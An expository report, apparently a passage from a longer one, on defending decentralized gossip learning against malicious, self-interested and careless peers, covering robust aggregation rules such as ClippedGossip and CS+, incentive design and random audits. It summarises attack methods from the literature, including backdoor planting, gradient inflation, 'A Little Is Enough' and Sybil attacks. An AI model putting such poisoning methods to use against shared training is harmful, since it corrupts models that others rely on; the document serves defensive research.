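# Decentralized learning with malicious peers, unreliable labels and no trusted server: defences and incentives

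## How peers train one model without a server, and how they can fail

Decentralized learning trains a single machine-learning model on many computers that send updates directly to one another, with no central server. Each computer, called a peer, keeps its own data, trains its own copy of the model and mixes that copy with those of a few other peers. Over many rounds, the copies become nearly identical. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records could train a diagnostic model this way.

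The scheme works if the peers do what they are supposed to. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, lists robustness to "malicious actors or contribution of unreliable data or labels" among the key challenges specific to the decentralized setting. It adds that incentives might help but may be harder to build without a trusted server.

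### Training with a server in the middle

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers. At any setting of these parameters, the gradient is the direction in which the model's error on the training data rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the data, which makes the gradient noisy but faster to compute. This version is called stochastic gradient descent.

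In federated learning, a server combines the results of training on many machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data and sends back the changed model, so the raw data never leave the phone. The server then averages these models, weighting each by the number of examples on its device, and uses the average as the model for the next round. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical application involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

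Averaging the parameters of two neural networks works when the models have not drifted too far apart. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognizers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either original model. A server keeps the models close by sending everyone the same model at the start of every round. Without a server, peers have to keep their copies close by constantly mixing them.

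### Gossip averaging

A central server is a single point of failure, and a group of collaborators may have nobody with both the machines and the standing to run one. It can also be slow. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) were mainly concerned with the congestion that occurs when every machine communicates with the same central node.

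In each round of Lian and colleagues' algorithm, a peer computes a gradient on its own data, averages its model with its neighbours' models, and then applies the gradient step to that average. A peer's neighbours are the peers it exchanges messages with directly. If the peers are connected in a ring, each communicates with only two others, however many peers there are, while a server with a thousand clients must communicate with all of them every round. Lian and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, their method converges at the same rate as the version with a server. In experiments on up to 112 graphics processors, it ran up to ten times faster than the server version when the network was slow.

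The method has changed little since then. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) applies it to images of tissue. Each node trains locally, then moves its model a fraction β of the way towards the mean of its neighbours' models. With two neighbours and β = 2/3, the node's own model and each neighbour's model have a weight of one third.

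The averaging step is much older than its use in machine learning. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) traces the idea back to John Tsitsiklis's doctoral thesis of 1984. The usual name is gossip averaging, and Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the update as

x_i ← x_i − η Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

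Here x_i is peer i's current model, the sum runs over its neighbours j, w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is a step size. Peer i measures how far its model is from each neighbour's and moves it a little towards each of them.

This process ends at the average of the starting values. The weights are symmetric, so whatever distance i moves because of j, j moves the same distance the other way because of i, and the total over all peers never changes. The differences between peers shrink every round, provided that the graph is connected and η is small enough that peers don't overshoot. If all peers end up with the same value and the total is unchanged, that value must be the average.

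The speed at which peers approach the average depends on the graph. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the average by at most 1 − ημ₂, where μ₂ is the algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix (a table of the links and their weights). μ₂ is low when the network is nearly split in two, because information can then pass between the two parts through only a few links.

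For example, suppose each "model" is a single number and three peers connected in a line hold 1, 2 and 3, with link weights of 1 and η = 1/3. After one round they hold 4/3, 2 and 8/3. The total is still 6, and the two outer peers have each moved a third of the way to the average, 2. After ten rounds both are within 0.02 of it.

### One liar and the average

Suppose a fourth peer joins the three honest peers and reports 98. The plain average of the four reports is (1 + 2 + 3 + 98) / 4 = 26, while the honest peers' average is 2. A liar who knows the other three numbers can make the average equal any value U by reporting 4U − 6.

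Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a rule combines the reports as a fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, one malicious participant can make the result any vector at all. The participant does this by sending a report that cancels the others' contributions and adds the target vector. Giving that participant a weight of zero would prevent the attack, but this requires knowing who is malicious.

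Repeated gossip makes the toy example worse. Suppose the fourth peer joins one end of the line and repeats 98 every round. The honest peers keep moving towards it, the total is no longer fixed, and all three end up at 98 instead of 26. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) notes that one such peer can drive all the honest ones to any value. But gossip copes rather well with peers that merely fall silent, because information can travel around them.

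A malicious update is harder to spot than 98 in a list with 1, 2 and 3, because real updates are vectors with millions or billions of entries, and honest peers with different data send different vectors. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see the honest updates may match their size and spread, which makes its own hard to detect. The usual remedy is robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits how far a few bad ones can move the result. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes this as effective when a trusted server does the aggregating.

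### Three kinds of bad participant

Researchers call a peer like the fourth one Byzantine, a term from work in the early 1980s on how computers can agree when some of them fail in arbitrary ways. In the threat model of *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), a Byzantine peer can send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. It knows the algorithm and every honest peer's data and model, and it colludes with other Byzantine peers. It cannot change an honest peer's state or tamper with messages between honest peers.

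The Byzantine model deliberately assumes the worst case. It covers faults regardless of motive, so a crashed machine or a buggy driver also counts as Byzantine. A guarantee proved against a Byzantine opponent also holds against milder ones that meet the same assumptions. However, the defender gives up any advantage it might have had against an opponent with ordinary, predictable aims.

*BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, by Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, divides participants by motive into Byzantine nodes, "rational" nodes that break the rules only to increase their own benefit, and altruistic nodes that always follow the rules. Machine learning needs one more distinction, because a peer can follow every rule and still send useless information.

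A *malicious* peer tries to make the model fail, either by making it useless in general or by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present, and otherwise works normally. The backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, so checking overall accuracy doesn't reveal it.

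A *self-interested* peer wants a good model, or a payment, on the best terms it can get. The familiar case is the free rider, which takes the model or the reward without doing the work. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, instead analyse peers that inflate their gradients to pull the shared model towards their own data.

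Their result for estimating a mean can be applied to the three honest peers above. If the peer holding 3 doubles its gradients at every step, the group settles at 2.25 instead of 2. That peer's squared error on its own data drops from 1 to about 0.56, while the group's average squared error rises by about 0.06. Unlike the liar with 98, this peer isn't trying to do damage, and it would stop if inflating its gradients hurt it more than it helped. Chen and Wang also consider a firm that adds noise to its gradients to spoil its competitors' models, which is closer to sabotage but still done for gain.

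An *honest but careless* peer shares the other peers' goal but harms the model unknowingly. Its camera may have a low resolution, a software bug may invert the pixels, or its user may tap "not relevant" by accident and create a wrong label. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. Wrong labels from honest error are called label noise, while labels changed on purpose to damage the model are called label poisoning. A neighbour who sees only the resulting update may have trouble telling the two apart.

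### What a server would do about them

Besides averaging updates, a server decides who takes part, which by itself blunts some attacks. If it draws a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, an attacker with one phone will rarely get a second turn, though one turn can be enough to plant a backdoor. The server can also cap the size of any single update, compare updates with each other, and test the new model on clean data that it holds back. If a participant keeps sending harmful updates, the server can stop inviting it.

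The server deals with self-interested participants mainly by recording what each one contributes. It can then pay them accordingly, or give a weaker model to those who contributed less. Many payment schemes rely heavily on the server for this. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard auction design, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Chen and Wang observe that the usual versions need one party to gather everyone's information and calculate the payments. The server can also use test data to find a careless peer whose updates make the model worse, and ask it to fix the problem, such as a faulty camera.

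In federated learning, the server cannot look at the training data. Avent and colleagues write that existing defences against backdoors need close inspection of the training data, a held-out set of similar data, or full control of training, and a federated server may have none of these. If the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, it can't see which participant sent a bad one. An attacker who captures the server controls the whole system. In *Decentralized Federated Learning*, Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024) describe removing server-related threats as a main motive for decentralizing, but warn that decentralizing brings new threats.

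Still, a lone peer is in a much weaker position. It sees only what its neighbours send, and the only test set it can be sure of is its own data, which may differ greatly from other peers' data. It can cut its link to a neighbour it distrusts, but other peers may stay connected to that neighbour. If anyone may join, an expelled participant can return under a new name, or under many names at once (a Sybil attack).

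### Some terms from mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules so that people pursuing their own interests do what the designer wants. This report uses four of its terms.

*Utility* is a number for how well a participant does out of the whole affair. Chen and Wang define it as the reward a peer gets from its final model, minus its net payments to its neighbours over the run. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody can raise their own utility by changing strategy alone. Plain averaging among the peers holding 1, 2 and 3 has no such equilibrium in honesty, since the peer with 3 gains by inflating. If each unit of squared error is worth one coin to that peer, doubling its gradients earns it about 0.44 coins, and an expected fine of half a coin would remove the temptation to double. (Somebody has to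 notice the inflation and collect the fine, of course.)

Rules are *incentive compatible* when following them is each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions. In the strong version, honesty is best whatever the others do. In the weaker version that Chen and Wang use, honesty is best on average if the others are honest too, except that a participant may still gain up to a small amount, ε, by cheating. They chose the weaker version partly because earlier work had shown that the strong one requires a central authority that knows everyone's true information.

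Finally, *individual rationality* means that taking part must not leave a participant worse off than staying away. This isn't guaranteed. Judged only on its own data, the peer holding 3 would do best to stay at 3 and never join. Real peers join because their own data are few and noisy, so the others' data help, but an entry deposit or the risk of an undeserved fine can cancel that benefit.

All four terms assume someone who cares about the scheme's payoffs. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) uses "rational" only for participants who maximize their direct payoff from the game, but acknowledges that a Byzantine participant may be maximizing something else. One example would be a saboteur paid by a competitor.

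Without a server, peers must either do its security work themselves or manage without it, and researchers disagree about which is better. Some would have each peer limit how much any neighbour can change its model, without trying to identify who is honest. Others would check the work that peers claim to have done and expel those who cheat. A third group would set payments and deposits so that honest work is each peer's most profitable option. Some doubt that these measures are enough without a trusted party to at least hold clean test data or decide who may join.

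## The view that each peer should limit its neighbours' influence

A peer can protect itself by capping how far any one message can move its model. The same cap applies to a saboteur, a machine with faulty memory and a hospital with mislabelled scans, so the peer doesn't need to work out which of them it is dealing with.

The case for robust aggregation is that it requires little. Peers don't need verified identities, deposits or good reputations, and the rules work on messages they already exchange. There is no shared test set that could leak and no judge who could be bribed. Because nobody decides which peers to exclude, an honest peer with unusual data can't be removed by mistake; at worst, its updates count for less. Where every peer can reach every other, He and colleagues conclude that training can drop the trusted server "without significant slowdowns".

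Some malicious influence always gets through, though. Research on robust aggregation is mostly about how much gets through and what a peer has to know beforehand to keep it small.

### Medians and trimmed means

Statisticians have long had ways to average data with outliers, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies two of them to gradients. In its setting, a master machine collects a gradient from every worker and combines them one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values for each parameter, then averages the rest. The fraction β must be below one half and should be at least the fraction of machines that are malicious.

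For the same reports of 1, 2, 3 and 98, the median is 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. The trimmed mean with β = 1/4 drops the 1 and the 98 and is also 2.5. Whatever the fourth peer reports, both results stay between 1.5 and 2.5.

A rule that always outputs zero is also immune to attack, as Yin and colleagues point out, but it learns nothing. They therefore asked how accurate a robust rule can be. Suppose there are m machines with n examples each, and a fraction α of the machines is malicious. For strongly convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point), they proved that no method can push the error in the learned parameters below the order of

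α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is the statistical error that would exist without an attack. With 100 machines, 10 of them malicious, and 10,000 examples on each, both terms are 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error, ignoring constants. The trimmed mean achieves this order of error. The median adds a term of 1/n, which is only 0.0001 here.

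These rates leave out the effect of the number of parameters. An attacker can keep every parameter within its normal spread of values and still push all of them slightly in a bad direction, and the small errors add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, when little is known about the distribution of the gradients, the two rules' worst-case error is larger than that of the best possible rules by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

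Yin and colleagues also assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution and that the master receives messages from all of them. A peer in a sparse network receives messages only from its neighbours, and the honest ones may draw their data from different distributions.

### Why a peer's neighbours are a biased sample

Suppose the three honest peers stand in a line, with values 1, 3 and 2 in that order, and no attacker is present. In each round, every peer replaces its value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours'. The peers converge to 15/7, or about 2.14, instead of the true average of 2. The middle peer's value counts for more because it enters three averages in each round, while each outer peer's value enters only two.

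Ordinary gossip avoids this because each link changes the models at its two ends by equal and opposite amounts. Taking a median or a trimmed mean of the received models breaks that balance, because one peer may use its neighbour's message while the neighbour discards the message it gets in return.

Medians can even stop information from spreading. Suppose two groups of three peers are fully connected internally and joined by a single link, with everyone in one group holding 0 and everyone in the other holding 6. Counting its own value, the linked peer in the first group sees 0, 0, 0 and 6, so its median is 0. The linked peer in the other group sees 6, 6, 6 and 0, so it stays at 6. No peer ever changes its value, although the average is 3. In a test without attackers, He and colleagues saw much the same thing happen to neural networks. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that robust averages of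 neighbours' parameters are biased on sparse graphs without added assumptions, such as that all peers have the same objective.

The later methods therefore work on differences. A peer subtracts its own model from each model it receives, limits the size of these differences, and uses the results to update its model. Its own model is the only input it knows is honest, and medians and trimmed means make no special use of it. In the example with two groups, the peer at 0 would shorten the difference of 6 to, say, 1, and take a small step towards the other group. Repeating this slowly brings the groups together.

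Starting from its own model also helps a peer when most of its neighbours are malicious. He and colleagues placed five honest peers with similar data in a ring, then attached enough malicious peers that most of one honest peer's neighbours were malicious. Trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all received models) failed, while the difference-based method of He and colleagues kept working.

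### ClippedGossip, step by step

That method is ClippedGossip. In each round, an honest peer i does the following:

1. It computes a gradient on a small sample of its own data and blends it into a running average of its past gradients, called momentum: new momentum = (1 − α) × old momentum + α × gradient, where α is now a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
2. It takes a step against the momentum and sends the resulting model, x_i, to its neighbours.
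3. It subtracts x_i from each model x_j that it receives. If the difference is longer than a radius τ_i, the peer shortens it to length τ_i without changing its direction.
4. It multiplies each of these differences by the weight of the link, W_ij, and adds them all to x_i.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j W_ij clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

The momentum is meant to counter attackers who hide a slight push inside the noise of the gradients and repeat it every round. The noise tends to cancel over time, but the push adds up. By averaging over many rounds, honest peers reduce the noise in their own models, which leaves less noise for an attacker to hide the push in.

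Suppose the earlier line of peers holding 1, 2 and 3 has a liar attached to the last peer, repeating 98. Every link has a weight of 1/3. Under plain gossip, the peer holding 3 jumps to about 34 in the first round. With a clipping radius of 1, the liar can pull it up by only 1/3, and its honest neighbour pulls it down by 1/3, so it stays at 3.

With a fixed radius, however, the liar raises the honest peers' total by 1/3 every round, and after about 850 rounds every honest peer is close to 98. The example exaggerates the danger, because gradient steps during training would keep pulling the honest peers back towards their data, but it shows why the radius needs to shrink as they come to agree.

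### What the convergence theorem promises

Let f be the honest peers' average loss and x̄ the average of their models. He and colleagues proved that, with a suitable radius, the squared length of f's gradient at x̄, averaged over the rounds of training, falls to the order of

δζ²/γ² + ε

A gradient of zero means that no small change to the model would reduce the loss any further, so this expression measures how far training stops short of that point. The symbols mean:

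- δ is the largest share of its mixing weight that any honest peer gives to malicious neighbours. The number of malicious peers in the whole network doesn't appear. One attacker with heavy links to everyone can do more harm than a crowd with light links.
- ζ² is the heterogeneity, a bound on the average squared distance between an honest peer's gradient and the honest average.
- γ is the spectral gap of the honest part of the network, a relative of the algebraic connectivity. One round of plain gossip among honest peers shrinks their distance from their average by at least a factor of 1 − γ. It is 1 when they are all connected to one another with equal weights, and 0 when they are cut into separate parts.
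- ε is the part of the error that more rounds of training can make as small as one likes.

The first term is the error floor, which further training cannot remove. If all honest peers had the same data distribution, ζ would be zero and so would the floor. In a fully connected network, γ is 1 and the floor is of order δζ², the same as for a comparable federated method with a server. Sparse networks have a much higher floor because their gap γ is smaller and the floor scales with 1/γ². The two graphs in the next tests have γ = 0.084 and γ = 0.131, which multiply δζ² by about 142 and 58. He and colleagues recommend adding a few random links, which is often easier than removing attackers.

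The theorem also requires a connected network of honest peers, a reasonably smooth loss, bounded noise and heterogeneity, and δ at most of order γ².

### Tests on a small world and a torus

He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with data that differed from peer to peer. The first network was a small-world graph. They placed ten honest peers in a ring, gave each link a 15% chance of being rewired to a random peer, and linked two attackers to randomly chosen honest peers. The second network was a torus, a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, with nine honest peers and two attackers.

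The attackers tried two crude methods, training on wrong labels and flipping bits in the updates, and two subtle ones. In "A Little Is Enough", they send the mean of the honest models shifted by a small multiple of their standard deviation. In inner product manipulation, they send a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. ClippedGossip did consistently well against all four on both graphs, and the geometric median came second. The defences generally did better on the torus, which has the larger γ.

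Unless the constants hidden in the theorem are very favourable, these tests lie outside the range that it covers. Under the weighting that He and colleagues used, a peer with two honest neighbours and one malicious one gives the attacker a weight of about 1/4, while γ² on the small-world graph is about 0.007. The tests are evidence that the method works better than the theorem guarantees, at least on an easy task with about a dozen peers and one run per setting.

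A smaller experiment tested the theory more directly. Four honest peers, two holding 0 and two holding 200, tried to agree on the average while two attackers interfered. Median and trimmed mean left large errors even when the attackers had little weight. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to δ/γ², which explained it better than δ or γ alone.

### A radius that no peer can compute

The "suitable radius" in the theorem is a problem. For peer i, it is

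τ_i = √( (1/δ_i) Σ_j W_ij E‖x_i − x_j‖² )

where the sum runs over i's honest neighbours only, δ_i is the weight of its malicious neighbours, and E denotes the expected value. To calculate this, a peer would have to know which of its neighbours are honest. But a peer that knew this could simply ignore the others, and would need no clipping at all. In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues object that this breaks the basic assumption of the whole problem.

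In practice, He and colleagues recommend a substitute without a theoretical guarantee. The peer sorts its neighbours by distance, keeps the closest ones until their total weight reaches 1 − δ, and computes the radius from those. This tends to give a radius slightly below the theoretical one, which limits attackers but slows convergence.

The two groups disagree about how much the choice of radius matters. He and colleagues tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 on a network of ten honest peers and two attackers, found similar accuracy throughout, and judged that the results were not very sensitive to the radius. Gaucher and colleagues call the radius a very sensitive parameter and say that nobody knows what happens when it is too small. The experiment is reassuring for the three attacks it included, but an attacker who knows the radius can design a different one. A radius that peers can compute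 and that a proof covers would be better.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* offers two such rules, though its analysis covers only the task of agreeing on an average. One uses a single threshold for the whole network, which requires some coordination, while the other needs only local information. The same three researchers then found a more general solution.

### Robust gossip and the CS+ rule

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues start from the ordinary gossip update and replace the weighted sum of differences with some other function F:

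x_i ← x_i − η F(x_i − x_j, for all neighbours j)

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is gossip averaging again. The aim is to find an F that stays close to the sum over the honest neighbours, whatever the malicious ones send. Write z_j for the difference x_i − x_j and w_j for the weight of the link. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, whenever the malicious neighbours' total weight is at most b,

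‖F − Σ w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρ b Σ w_j ‖z_j‖²

with both sums over the honest neighbours only. The left side is the squared error. On the right, b measures how much weight the attackers have and ρ how well the rule copes with them; smaller is better. The right side also shrinks as honest peers come to agree. Once they agree completely it is zero, and the attackers can no longer move anyone. A fixed clipping radius can never meet this condition, which fits the slow drift towards 98 in the earlier example.

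The rule that Gaucher and colleagues recommend is CS+, short for clipped sum. When all links have a weight of 1, b is simply the largest number of malicious neighbours that a peer may have. The peer ranks the differences by size, takes the 2b-th largest size as the threshold, shortens everything above it to that length, and adds up the results. (The printed definition also divides by the number of neighbours, but the proof uses the plain sum, as the condition requires.)

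Suppose a peer's honest neighbours give differences of 1, 2, −1 and 3, a malicious one gives 50, and b = 1. The second-largest size is 3, so the peer shortens 50 to 3. The clipped sum is 1 + 2 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, while the honest sum is 5 and the plain sum would be 55. The clipped sum is therefore off by 3, and the squared error of 9 is within the limit of 2 × 1 × (1 + 4 + 1 + 9) = 30 that the condition sets for ρ = 2. If the malicious neighbour had sent a million instead of 50, the clipped sum would still be 8.

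Setting the threshold at the length of the 2b-th largest difference limits two sources of error. One is the malicious differences that get through, each no longer than the threshold, and the other is whatever the peer cuts off honest differences. At most b of the 2b largest differences are malicious, so at least b honest ones are as long as the threshold or longer. The harm that attackers can do is therefore never more than the length of some honest differences, and these appear on the right side of the condition. With a higher threshold, a malicious difference could be longer than every honest one, while a lower threshold would cut off more honest information than the proof needs.

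Another rule, which Gaucher and colleagues call the geometric trimmed sum, discards the b largest differences. In the example, it removes the 50 and gives exactly 5. But if the attacker sends −2.9 instead, the peer discards the honest 3, keeps the −2.9 and gets −0.9, so it moves in the wrong direction. CS+ gives 2 in the same situation. On a fully connected network with equal weights, the geometric trimmed sum is the same as nearest-neighbour averaging, an earlier method in which each peer averages only the models closest to its own.

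They worked out a value of ρ for each rule, and also for two that no peer could use in practice:

| Rule | What happens to large differences | ρ | Can a peer compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric trimmed sum | The largest ones, up to weight b, are dropped | 4 | Yes, given b |
| ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius | Shortened to that radius | 4 | No |
| CS+ | Shortened to the 2b-th largest size | 2 | Yes, given b |
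| Ideal clipping | Shortened to the b-th largest honest size | 1 | No |

The value of ρ determines how much attack the network can tolerate. Plain gossip's shrinking factor of 1 − ημ₂ per round becomes 1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb), where μ₂ is now the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. CS+ is guaranteed to make progress as long as 4b < μ₂.

This guarantee covers a single round. Over many rounds the honest peers converge on one value, but attackers can shift the honest peers' average a little each time, and the shifts accumulate. After several rounds the honest peers may agree more closely but be further from the true average than after one. In training, this again produces an error floor that grows with the heterogeneity of the data. Exchanging models several times between gradient steps lowers the floor but requires more communication.

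Gaucher and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST with 26 honest peers in two tightly knit groups. CS+ held up well, but the trimmed sum and ClippedGossip performed badly under an attack designed to exploit the shape of the network. The researchers took some care to make the attacks strong, because peers using any rule that trims can discard the messages from a clumsy attack and train as if nobody had attacked, which makes the rule look better than it is. Their image-classification tests used one random seed per setting, so small differences between the rules mean little.

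### The number that peers must know in advance

With CS+, a peer doesn't need to know who is malicious, but it still has to know b, the largest total weight its malicious neighbours could have. Suppose a second attacker joins the one in the example and also sends 50, while the peer still assumes b = 1. The second-largest size is now 50, so the peer clips nothing and the sum is 105.

A peer that sets b too high also learns slowly from its honest neighbours. If there is no attacker and the honest differences are 1, 2, −1 and 3, the true sum is 5, but CS+ gives 4 with b = 1 and only 2 with b = 2. The trimmed mean requires the same kind of guess for β, and so does He and colleagues' practical radius for δ.

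A common rule for weighting links slightly limits a malicious peer's influence. It gives each link a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of neighbours of whichever peer on the link has more. A malicious peer can lie about how many neighbours it has, but its link to an honest peer with d_i neighbours can never weigh more than 1/(d_i + 1). The honest peer can check that limit by itself, but not how many of its neighbours belong to the same attacker. He and colleagues treat such Sybil attacks as a separate problem, whose solutions sometimes need complex infrastructure such as a blockchain.

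Knowing b also lets peers update without waiting for every message. Otherwise, attackers could halt training by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues show that a peer can proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, and that the guarantee still holds with ρ at most doubled.

### Faster convergence and noisy links

Several papers from 2026 try to make robust training faster or extend it to worse conditions. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) treat the output of a robust rule as the true gradient plus a bounded error. This lets them reuse existing results on optimization with inexact gradients instead of writing a new proof for every algorithm.

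Their main gain is speed. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds that grows with the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. Their accelerated method needs a number that grows with √κ. If κ is 100, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100. In exchange, it tolerates fewer attackers. In the worst case, the tolerable share of malicious clients falls from the order of 1/κ to 1/κ^1.5, or from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 here, leaving out constants. (Earlier accelerated methods managed 1/κ² or less.)

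A second method speeds up training by using an easily computed approximation of the overall loss, calculated on a small data set or by a trusted client. It is about as robust as plain gradient descent, but it requires some of the trust that robust aggregation was meant to remove. In tests on MNIST, both methods needed far fewer rounds than gradient descent. The proofs assume a server with clients and convex losses, so they don't cover gossip or neural networks.

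*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) also addresses the peer-to-peer setting. Its method, GT-PD, combines clipping around a peer's own model, random dropping of links, and gradient tracking, in which peers maintain a running estimate of the whole network's gradient. On MNIST, one version beat trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points under stealthy attacks. Training still converged when the attackers got past the random dropping, so the clipping evidently provided much of the protection.

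Radio links add another difficulty because they distort honest models too. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 devices, 33 of them malicious, that pass models around a ring over noisy analog channels. Noise builds up from hop to hop because each model descends from models that have already crossed many links. An attacker can exploit this by sending the average of the honest models with one parameter badly altered. The average contains less noise than any single honest model, so the attacker's model may appear to be the best.

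In FedSharp, each device keeps the latest models from its 2b predecessors in the ring, at least b of which must be honest. It first compares these models with their coordinate-wise median and rejects any whose deviation is concentrated in a few parameters. It then averages the b remaining models with the lowest loss on its own data, which also cancels much of the noise. Finally, it trains on that data with one penalty that favours models robust to small disturbances and another that keeps the model close to the average it started with.

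FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, depending on the attack and on how the data were spread. Basil, an earlier method in which each device picks the single best model it has received, reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil reached 10.0% to 30.5%.

The gap on MNIST is too wide to be luck, but transmission noise explains much of it. Basil deteriorated even with no attackers present, and under one of the two attacks it deteriorated despite rejecting every malicious model. Much of the gap might disappear over ordinary internet connections, which correct transmission errors. FedSharp also had the advantage of storing 66 models on each device and taking five local training steps per turn, compared with 10 models and one step for Basil. A third of the devices were malicious, but each device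 was given an upper limit of 33 on their number, and no attacker could forge an identity.

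## The view that work should be checked and cheats expelled

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier decentralized defences and found that, like ClippedGossip, every one with a convergence proof leaves a lasting error. If honest peers could find the attackers and cut them off, the harm would stop. The remaining peers could then go back to plain averaging, which makes full use of their information.

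Checking can also help where there aren't multiple values for robust aggregation to compare. A very large model may not fit on one machine, so peers divide its layers among themselves and each passes its intermediate results to the next, which is called pipeline parallelism. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that each peer then has only the previous peer's output and nothing to compare it with. If a malicious peer sends a list of zeros, the next peer can't tell whether zeros are the right answer. They call for detection at every stage of the pipeline, though they assume that the peers at the first and last stages, who own the data and the labels, are honest.

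Recomputing every update would at least double the work, so auditors can check a random sample instead. Suppose they recompute a fraction q of all updates and always recognise a false one when they check it. A peer that cheats k times escapes with probability (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.05 and k = 50, that is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If a peer keeps cheating, the auditors catch it on its 20th cheat on average.

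But a peer that cheats only once escapes 95% of the time, so sampling works better against attacks that need many rounds than against a backdoor that an attacker can plant in one. The formula also assumes that auditors are honest and that nobody can predict the checks. If 40% of the auditors are accomplices who approve everything, the effective q drops to 0.03, and a peer that cheats 50 times escapes 22% of the time.

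### Random audits among peers

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built a full protocol around such audits. It is meant for groups that pool their computers to train a model on public data. Every peer has the whole data set and can reach every other peer, and fewer than half of the peers are malicious. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples that a public random seed selects for it. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation.
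2. The peer splits its gradient into as many parts as there are peers. It publishes a hash of each part (a short fingerprint that changes if any digit of the original changes) and sends one part to each peer.
3. Each peer combines all the versions of its own part using CenteredClip, a robust aggregation rule that clips updates around a common centre. It sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers draw a shared random number. Each picks a number in secret and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are out, the peers reveal their numbers and combine them. Nobody can change a number after seeing the others, and the peers can ban anyone who refuses to reveal one.
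5. The shared number selects one or more validators and a peer for each of them to check. A validator skips its own next gradient and instead recomputes the other peer's last one, then compares the hashes.
6. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the peer, and everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the accused if the accusation is right and the accuser if it is wrong.

The order of the steps matters, because attackers have to commit to their gradients before anyone knows who will face a check.

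A peer could also cheat in step 3 by returning a false combination. To catch this, the peers use the shared random number to pick a random direction, and each publishes how far the clipped difference between its gradient and the combined result points in that direction. If the combination is correct, these numbers add up to zero. The peers can check this without sending the gradients again.

Sometimes only the victim can see misconduct, as when a peer sends its part to every other peer except one. The victim can then demand that the others remove both the offender and the victim. Each demand removes at least one malicious peer and at most one honest one, so attackers cannot use these demands to gain a majority.

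The protocol adds little overhead. Each peer sends the usual gradient data plus extra data that grows with the square of the number of peers, but not with the size of the model. The main overhead is the validators' time. CenteredClip lengthened each training step by less than 4%, even during an attack.

With this protocol, attackers can expect to cheat only a finite number of times before the others ban them, and clipping limits the harm each time. Gorbunov and colleagues used this to bound how many steps training needs before the length of the gradient falls to ε. For non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, two of the terms in the bound are

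σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

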